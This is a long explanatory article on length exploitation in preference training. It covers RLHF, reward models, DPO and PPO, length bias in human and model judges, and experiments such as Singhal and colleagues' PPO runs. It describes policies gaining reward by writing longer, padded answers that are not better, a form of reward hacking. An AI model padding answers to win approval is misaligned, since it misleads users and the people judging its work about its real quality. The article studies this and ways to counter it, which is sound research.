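# Length and verbosity exploitation in preference-trained language models

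## How preference training works and what counts as length exploitation

In preference training, people, or language models standing in for them, compare answers, and a chatbot's model learns to write the kind they prefer. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) places RLHF between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. It describes RLHF as mainly affecting style. Models often write longer answers after preference training. Some of the extra length is useful, but researchers use the term "length exploitation" for the part that wins approval without improving the answer.

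Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *RM-Bench*, a test set for reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human approval. They used one such model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, to score three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Three sentences and one reward model cannot show how common this is, but training a chatbot to raise that score would reward the closing phrase more than correct physics.

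### From example answers to a reward model

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to reproduce good answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this step for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers then use two copies of the fine-tuned model. One is the policy, which preference training will change. The other is the reference model, which stays frozen as a record of where the policy started.

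The next step is to collect preference pairs. Labelers see several answers to one prompt and say which they prefer, so that each pair has a winner and a loser. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. A label records which answer won but not why, so if the winner was both more accurate and longer, the pair is equally good evidence that labelers prefer accuracy and that they prefer length.

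To turn these choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73 percent chance and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. If we read the Schrödinger's cat scores this way, the gap of 0.18 means that the padded wrong answer should beat the short correct one about 54 percent of the time. An optimizer can exploit even this slight preference if it is consistent. The model also combines everything raters care about into a single score, so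 a little more length can make up for a little less accuracy.

The reward model is typically the fine-tuned model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Its parameters $\phi$ change so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

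where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data. Any feature that tells winners from losers lowers this loss. Length is an easy one to pick up if longer answers win more than half the time, as they do in the common datasets.

### Optimizing the policy with PPO

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The usual algorithm in the early work was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which moves the policy in small steps. The objective is

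$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ the probability that the reference model gives it. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets its price.

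The KL penalty is there because the reward model was trained on answers close to the reference model's, and its scores become less dependable further away. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) defines overoptimization as pushing the reward model's score so hard that the true objective suffers. In that paper's reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the starting model but brought no measurable gain in true reward. The penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the reference model, not on whether its answers improve, so the policy can move toward longer answers as easily as toward better ones.

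Best-of-n sampling and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also optimize against a reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies best-of-n sampling alongside PPO. In this method, the policy writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change, but the selected answers follow a distribution with a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the policy. GRPO, a later reinforcement learning algorithm described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and credits each answer with its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

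### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same objective and removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

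In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the formula impractical to use directly. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

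The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

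This is a classification loss: for each preference pair, the policy has to give the winner the higher score. The score is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and it says how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model did. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with most weight on the pairs that the implicit reward gets most wrong.

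In DPO, the policy itself serves as the reward model. It learns from the same preference labels, which still don't specify why one answer was preferred. Unlike PPO, standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so nothing scores the policy's new answers during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, whereas PPO penalizes drift throughout training. The paper lists "length hacking" as a failure of both methods.

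Length also affects the implicit reward because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which makes its log-ratio a sum with one term per token. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives the winner a 90 percent chance of being preferred only if the two log-ratios differ by about 22, a factor of 3.5 billion in probability. If the whole difference comes from the winner, each token of a 20-token winner must be on average three times as probable as under the reference model, while a 200-token winner needs an increase of only about 12 percent per token. This does not prove that DPO will favour long answers, since a small decrease per token in a long loser can produce the same difference. But it explains why several corrected objectives divide by length or subtract a term for it.

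### Four things that go by the name of length

Discussions of "length bias" conflate properties of the content, the wording, the judge and the trained policy.

Some answers are longer because they say more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, prompted GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers and had GPT-4 judge them. Detailed answers won most often and concise ones least. But when the researchers repeated an ordinary answer three times, it lost to the single copy, so at least in this test the judge did not favor length alone. People may also have good reason to like detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for reward models, acknowledges that human preferences may never be fully independent of length. A correction that eliminates the correlation between reward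 and length could therefore remove detail that readers want.

Verbosity means using more words for the same content. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a way to produce it. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten with every point repeated.

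Length bias is the tendency of a judge, human or model, to favour the longer of two equally good answers. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the doubled lists to the originals in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. Humans can also favour longer answers. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found that crowd workers rated answers of about 100 words with several major errors above correct answers of about 50 words. One of the faulty answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Expert annotators preferred the correct short answers. This comparison isolates the effect of length less well than the doubled lists do, because a 50-word answer contains less information and the rating criteria mentioned level of detail.

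Reward models can also be biased toward concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, with one solution in each pair made verbose. An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 84 percent of the time when it was verbose and 50 percent when it was concise. Four newer reward models all did better when the correct solution was concise.

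Length exploitation occurs when a policy gains reward or wins from such a bias by writing longer answers that are not better. "Exploitation" does not imply intent, since training makes longer answers more probable when they score higher. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives a recent example. Under ordinary GRPO with a reward model, Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant of GRPO that takes length into account raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens. The researchers describe this gain as comparable to ordinary GRPO's or better, so the policy did not need the additional thousand tokens to reach a similar score.

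The second training run makes that example persuasive. Without it, the doubling in length could have meant that the policy had learned to include steps and caveats its earlier answers lacked. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) accept that length can be a legitimate thing to optimize, and they use two checks beyond comparing averages. One compares answers of similar length from before and after training to see whether the reward still rises. The other replaces the reward model with a reward for length alone and measures how much of the apparent improvement this reproduces. Even a large increase in length doesn't show exploitation by itself. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that DPO policies wrote far longer answers than the preferred ones in their training data, but they still had to test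 separately whether the answers were better.

A correlation between length and score also does not prove that a judge rewards length itself. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model judges grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, mostly with the examiners' official answer or scoring guide at hand. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and scored almost the same, 0.875 of full marks against 0.868. Lin's explanation is that, within a question, the answer that covers more of what the examiners want is both longer and better. This seems largely right, but with only two model families, the nearly equal averages could also reflect a length bonus that made up for slightly weaker answers.

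*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effect of length more directly by giving five model judges two kinds of controlled pairs. Some pairs set an answer beside a padded version of itself, which a fair judge would call a tie. Others set a complete answer beside a cut-off version of itself, where the longer one should win. All five judges usually chose the complete answer. On the padded pairs, three leaned towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter.

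Each kind of evidence about length has limits. Preference datasets show how often the longer answer wins, but not whether it was better. Rewritten pairs hold the content fixed, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that rewriting can also change fluency and style. Separately sampled answers are hard to match for quality. Training experiments can show that a given reward or loss causes longer answers, at least for the models and data tested. Benchmarks adjusted for length estimate how much of a win rate would remain at equal length, but the estimate depends on the adjustment being right. Training runs that penalize length show what the policy does when padding no longer raises its reward, including whether it switches to another feature that raters like.

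## How strongly human raters, model judges and reward models favour longer answers

In public preference datasets, preferred answers are on average 5 to 36 percent longer than rejected ones. Park and colleagues measured the gap in two datasets with human labels: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and Reddit TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in four others. LMSYS Arena records users' votes between the answers of more than 70 models. GPT-4 judged the answers in AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. The RLHFlow collection merges several open datasets, including HH and UltraFeedback.

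| Dataset | Who judged | Mean length, preferred | Mean length, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | People | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | 5% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | 8% |
| LMSYS Arena | People | 191.6 words | 159.8 words | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325.4 words | 239.4 words | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198.3 words | 175.5 words | 13% |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 167.3 words | 140.0 words | 19% |

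In HH, the length gap between preferred and rejected answers is 3.9 tokens, about a twentieth of the standard deviation in answer length (about 74 tokens). The gap in TL;DR is smaller, at 2.7 tokens, but it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so length separates preferred from rejected answers better there.

The AlpacaEval gap may be partly due to the benchmark's design. Each pair compares an answer from one of 258 models with one from GPT-4. If the weaker models tend to write short answers, GPT-4's longer ones will win many comparisons on quality alone.

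### Always picking the longer answer

Counting how often the longer answer wins is a more direct test than comparing average lengths, since a few very long winners can raise the mean. If length had nothing to do with the labels, the longer answer would win half the time. Singhal and colleagues found that it won 55.7 percent of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6 percent in Stack, where upvotes on Stack Exchange decided between technical answers.

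The figure for their third dataset, RLCD, was 63.1 percent, but it doesn't measure readers' preferences, because nobody compared the answers. RLCD's creators generated the preferred and rejected answers automatically from different prompts, for example by requesting unhelpful output for the rejected one. The figure therefore reflects how a model writes when asked to be unhelpful.

The length rule's 55.7 percent accuracy on WebGPT is poor, but the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on that dataset, starting from a language model with 7 billion parameters, picked the preferred answer only 61.5 percent of the time. The reward models for Stack and RLCD reached 70 and 80 percent. On each dataset, the length rule's gain over the 50 percent expected from guessing is between 44 and 50 percent of the reward model's gain. This does not prove that the reward models relied on length, because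 they could have picked the same winners for better reasons, but the scores they gave are stronger evidence that they did.

### From a slight imbalance to a strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between length and reward within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, then averaged the results across sets. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because the answers in each set share a prompt, the correlation cannot come from some questions needing longer answers than others.

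WebGPT has the smallest imbalance in its labels and the strongest correlation in its reward model. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that the reward is a bonus for length plus everything else that the model has learned about an answer, $r = a\ell + q$, where $\ell$ is the length, $a$ is a positive number and $q$ is unrelated to length. The correlation between reward and length is then

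$$\rho = \frac{a\,s_\ell}{\sqrt{a^2 s_\ell^2 + s_q^2}}$$

where $s_\ell$ and $s_q$ are the standard deviations of $\ell$ and $q$. The bonus does not have to be large for the correlation to be high. It only has to be large compared with everything else. If the model has learned little else, $q$ hardly varies from one answer to the next, and even a tiny bonus gives a correlation close to 1.

A reward model given only which of two answers is longer would fit the WebGPT labels best by scoring the longer answer 0.23 higher, since the logistic function turns that gap into a probability of 55.7 percent. It would rank every pair by length and be wrong about 44 percent of them. Real reward models learn more than this. Under the formula, a correlation of 0.72 means that length and everything else contribute about equally to the spread of the scores.

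Singhal and colleagues also examined which training pairs their reward models had learned, by tracking the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's over several passes through the data. For most pairs this gap stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell with any confidence which answer was preferred. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the gap was large and positive, but it was the shorter one in the overwhelming majority of pairs with a large negative gap, where the model was confidently wrong. A fairly small set of easy pairs seems to teach the model a rule about length, which it then applies where the rule fails.

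If the imbalance in the labels causes the correlation, balancing the training pairs by length should remove the correlation. When the researchers did this, the correlation fell to slightly below zero on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD most of the correlation remained, so the imbalance can't be the whole cause there.

The correlation is weaker on HH. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, report Pearson coefficients of 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 in setups built on the language models BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca. They call the relationship strong, but 0.18 seems too low for that description. The lower figures are consistent with the small length gap in HH's labels, though the two teams measured correlation differently. Singhal and colleagues averaged it over sets of answers to the same prompt, while Shen and colleagues give a single coefficient for the evaluation data. All these reward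 models date from 2023, and several newer ones do better when the correct answer is the shorter one.

Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder that affects the reward the model learns and is also associated with the features that make an answer good, perhaps because annotators tend to prefer longer sentences. A reward model that relies on length can therefore score well on test data but fail when a policy starts producing long answers without those features.

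### People compared with model judges

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour length, bold text and lists, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. The length gap is 36 percent in AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judged, and 20 percent in LMSYS Arena, which people judged. But GPT-4 also judged UltraFeedback, where the gap is only 13 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instructions explain the smaller gap. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average score decided the label. Judges in the other datasets gave only an overall preference. If this explanation is right, the instructions may matter as much as the choice of judge. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so we can't tell from the table whether people or GPT-4 favour length more.

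*DeepRepoQA* (2026) had people and models judge the same answers to questions about code repositories. The models were stricter than the people, but less so on longer answers. Their scores averaged 4.85 points below the human scores for answers under 100 words, but only 1.16 points below for answers of 100 to 300 words. The difference between the model score and the human score (model minus human) had a correlation of 0.18 with answer length, so length accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in that difference. Subtracting the human score removes any quality that people noticed, but also any length bias that people and models share, so the 3 percent measures only how much more the models favour length than people do.

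To learn whether length itself sways people, researchers have to vary it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, with prompts asking for excellent, good or intermediate work. Fifty-one lawyers took part, and in pairwise comparisons they chose the answer from the higher intended level 66.9 percent of the time. Because the higher-level answers also tended to be longer, the researchers generated new versions of the lower-level answers so that the longer answer in each pair became the shorter one. Returning lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs.

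The analysis assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, about 66 percent of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. If the same share held for the whole dataset, length would be associated with about 11 of the 17 percentage points by which the better answers' win rate exceeded chance.

That is a large effect for experienced professionals reading work in their own field, but Yang and colleagues decline to call it a bias. This seems right, because good legal work often deals with exceptions and details that take space to explain. When Claude regenerates a weaker answer at greater length, the new answer may also cover more of them, so the experiment may have changed quality as well as length.

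The same group of lawyers also scored answers against detailed lists of criteria. Scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for choosing between two answers. It also separated the quality levels less well, with the higher-quality answer scoring higher only 54.2 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have been quick partly because the lawyers used shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. If so, pairwise choices, which preference training normally uses, may be more influenced by length than scores against criteria.

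### Differences among model judges

Soumik's test with padded and cut-off answers gives an idea of how much judges differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 50 padded pairs, which covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and instruction following. The base answers averaged 64 words and the padded versions 178. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means it always chose the longer answer. In the 25 cut-off pairs, the complete answers averaged 485 words and the cut versions kept about 40 percent of that.

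| Judge | Preference for longer, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, criteria and both orders | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

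With the plain prompt, Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, which is only weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, Claude instead leaned slightly towards the longer answer, and GPT-4o leaned clearly towards it. For most of these judges, asking for reasoning made length matter more.

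In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expansion" was shorter than the base answer. Soumik appropriately used actual length to measure the judges' preference for length, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer is not the padded one. The scores therefore mix a preference for padding with a preference for longer answers of other kinds.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no preference for longer answers among 21 judges from nine providers, including all five of Soumik's and models released as recently as March 2026. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,391 comparisons that human experts had also judged. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, and every correlation was below 0.011. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for length in the expansion test, had a correlation of 0.0011. The researchers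 conclude that verbosity no longer needs to be the first priority when validating judges under standard pairwise prompts, though they warn against generalizing from one prompt and one measure.

Both results could be right. The two answers in an expansion pair are meant to have the same content, so a judge can compare little besides their length and wording. MT-Bench answers also differ in accuracy and completeness, and these differences can hide a preference for length that affects the judgment only when two answers are otherwise close.

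Correlations this close to zero are still a little odd, because if longer answers tend to be more complete, even an unbiased judge should choose them somewhat more often. The differences among the 21 judges also mean very little, since chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.02 in a sample of this size. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models. Those models might behave differently with it on, since asking for reasoning changed several judges' preferences in Soumik's test.

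On Russian text, *REPA* (2025) found that GigaChat Lite chose the longer answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases, depending on the type of error under review, while GigaChat Max and T-Lite-it-1.0 stayed below 40 percent. The shorter answer may have been the better one more often, so a rate below 50 percent doesn't show that a judge favours short answers, and the difference between judges is more informative than either figure alone.

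The association is much larger in medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares answers to the same question rated by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and its position in the order. In one dataset, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average (95 percent interval 1.20 to 1.43) and scored 0.59 higher against set criteria. In a second dataset, of conversations, the difference in rank was 1.66 places after two turns and 3.00 after six.

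Controlling for which model wrote the answer rules out one explanation other than length bias, that better models happen to write more. Longer answers may still be favoured because they cover more of what is needed, which is the explanation Lin gave for examination answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes work by Hu and colleagues, who attribute the higher win rates of long answers mainly to the added information. The medical figures cannot show how much of the gain comes from such information.

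## Training experiments with PPO

A reward model's preference for long answers matters if a policy learns to exploit it. Researchers had noticed before 2023 that answers get longer during PPO training, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues investigated it that year in what became the founding study of length in RLHF.

The PPO experiments trained Llama-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, against the study's reward models for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Each run started from a publicly available fine-tuned model and lasted 150 to 200 steps. On 500 held-out prompts per dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Generation stopped at about 256 tokens, so the Stack answers had little room to grow.

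### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Rewards rose along with length on all three datasets. To separate the two, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. The weighted average of these differences is the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

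Here $w_b$ is the share of all answers, from both models together, that fall in bucket $b$. Dividing this gain by the total rise in reward gives the share of the improvement that remains among answers of similar length.

A made-up example with two length buckets shows how little of a reward gain can come from anything other than longer answers. Suppose short answers earn 0.1 and long ones 0.9, and a fifth of the answers are long before training, so the average reward is 0.26. Training raises the share of long answers to four fifths and adds 0.02 to the reward in each bucket. The new average is $0.2 \times 0.12 + 0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.76$. The total gain is 0.50, but only 0.02 of it, or 4 percent, comes from higher rewards within the buckets.

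The results for WebGPT were even more lopsided than this example:

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |

The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because training lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets contain many answers from both models. The researchers therefore added a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlap more, and the share was still only 15 percent. The high share on Stack is probably due in part to the limit on generation length, since the policy couldn't produce much longer outputs and had to gain reward in other ways.

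The analysis also explains a gain in reward, not quality. If a longer answer receives a higher reward because it includes a useful extra step, the calculation still attributes the gain to length.

### Rewarding length alone

For a more direct test, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and ran PPO with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

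This reward is highest when an answer has exactly the target length $L$, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a simpler way to get long answers, they also sampled eight from the starting model and kept the longest. They used AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, to compare the results with the starting model's ordinary answers. Each cell gives the average length in tokens and the win rate over the starting model.

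| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO rewarded for length only | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| The same without a KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The reward for length did about as well as the learned reward on every dataset. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so none of the three differences between the first two rows means much. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length came close to ordinary PPO even though its answers were about half as long. Most of the 130 tokens that ordinary PPO added there seem to have raised its win rate very little.

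Training for length beat picking the longest of eight samples on WebGPT and RLCD, which is odd because its answers were shorter. Picking the longest sample only selects among answers that the starting model already writes, and the longest may be the one that rambles, whereas PPO changes the model itself. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty then steers the model towards better kinds of long answer, because repetitive or broken text would be improbable under the reference model and so incur a large penalty, while more descriptive text adds length with a smaller penalty. The runs without a KL penalty support this, since their answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer but won less often. There was no such gap to explain on Stack, where all four methods scored about the same.

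AlpacaFarm's simulated judge may favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. If it does, length would raise the scores of both kinds of PPO and could hide a real improvement that only the learned reward produced. The longest-of-eight results show that the judge did not favour length indiscriminately, but they do not rule out a partial bias. The researchers also chose the target lengths after seeing which values lengthened answers without making them too long, so the simple reward included some human judgment.

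Human comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning does more than make outputs longer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper, the policy trained on human feedback beat the supervised baseline at every summary length. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that people preferred RLHF summaries to those of the fine-tuned model 73 percent of the time. The RLHF summaries were also longer, averaging 161 characters compared with 132. A logistic regression put the win rate at 61 percent for summaries of equal length, so about half of the margin above 50 percent was associated with length. For helpful dialogue, the same adjustment lowered the win rate only from 64 to 61 percent. These estimates depend on whether the regression captured how length affects people's choices, which is uncertain, as the paper notes. Still, they are consistent with more real improvement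 than the WebGPT run is.

### Attempts to stop the growth during PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO that should have made the policy look for reward elsewhere:

- They tripled the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, to keep the policy closer to the reference model and so to its original length.
- They added a length term to the reward, $R' = R + (1 - \text{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a running average of the rewards' standard deviation and $N$ is about the starting model's average length. An answer twice as long as $N$ then scores one standard deviation lower than an answer of length $N$ with the same original reward.
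- They omitted answers more than 24 tokens longer than $N$ from the updates and put randomly chosen answers from the same batch in their place.
- They rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, a common way to stabilize PPO.

They also changed the reward model's training data in three ways, and the last three rows below show the results. Each cell again gives average length and win rate, but the win rate is now against ordinary PPO, so 50 percent means equally good.

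| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers omitted | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Balanced pairs | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
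| Augmented pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Truncated pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the changes to PPO kept answers at their original length, and all of them reduced reward, with the runs that worked losing between 27 and 64 percent of ordinary PPO's reward gain. On WebGPT, this loss hardly affected the judge's results. With rescaled rewards, answers were about 100 tokens shorter than under ordinary PPO and won 49 percent of comparisons. On Stack and RLCD, every change that worked made answers significantly worse by the judge's standard.

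"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. Singhal and colleagues take these failures as a sign of how much PPO depends on length. This explanation fits WebGPT, where almost all of the gain came from length. It fits Stack less well, because the length penalty failed there too even though about half of the gain remained among answers of similar length. A badly calibrated penalty could also have caused the failure.

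In other experiments, training with a KL penalty also produced shorter outputs than training without one. Shen and colleagues trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts with and without the penalty. The summaries averaged 51 in length with it and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58 percent of the time. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO's answers approached the model's maximum length, while a version with a KL penalty kept them shorter. But raising an existing penalty had little effect on length on Stack and RLCD, so developers can't rely on the penalty to control length.

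A hard length limit can work for short tasks. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's summarization work with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Any summary that did not end within 53 tokens, the length of the longest human-written reference summary, received a fixed score of −1. GPT-3.5 preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references nearly 80 percent of the time. The policy could still gain from length by using more of the 53 tokens, though in a way that a reader might welcome. In one example, the starting model's summary is a single plain sentence, while the PPO policy's summary drops pronouns and articles to fit in several more details.

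### Changing the reward model's data

Balancing the pairs by length produced the clearest success. The researchers discarded pairs until the longer answer won half the time at every length difference. With a reward model trained on the balanced Stack data, PPO shortened the average answer from 203 tokens to 148, and the judge preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO 57 percent of the time.

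The correction lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 70 to 61.9 percent on Stack, from 80 to 73.1 percent on RLCD, and from 61.5 to 52.6 percent on WebGPT, which is barely better than guessing. A fair correction should cause some of this loss, because the held-out labels also favour longer answers and a model that ignores length can't use that pattern to predict them. But a reward model with 52.6 percent accuracy has learned almost nothing from the data about preferences other than length, so its scores give PPO little useful signal.

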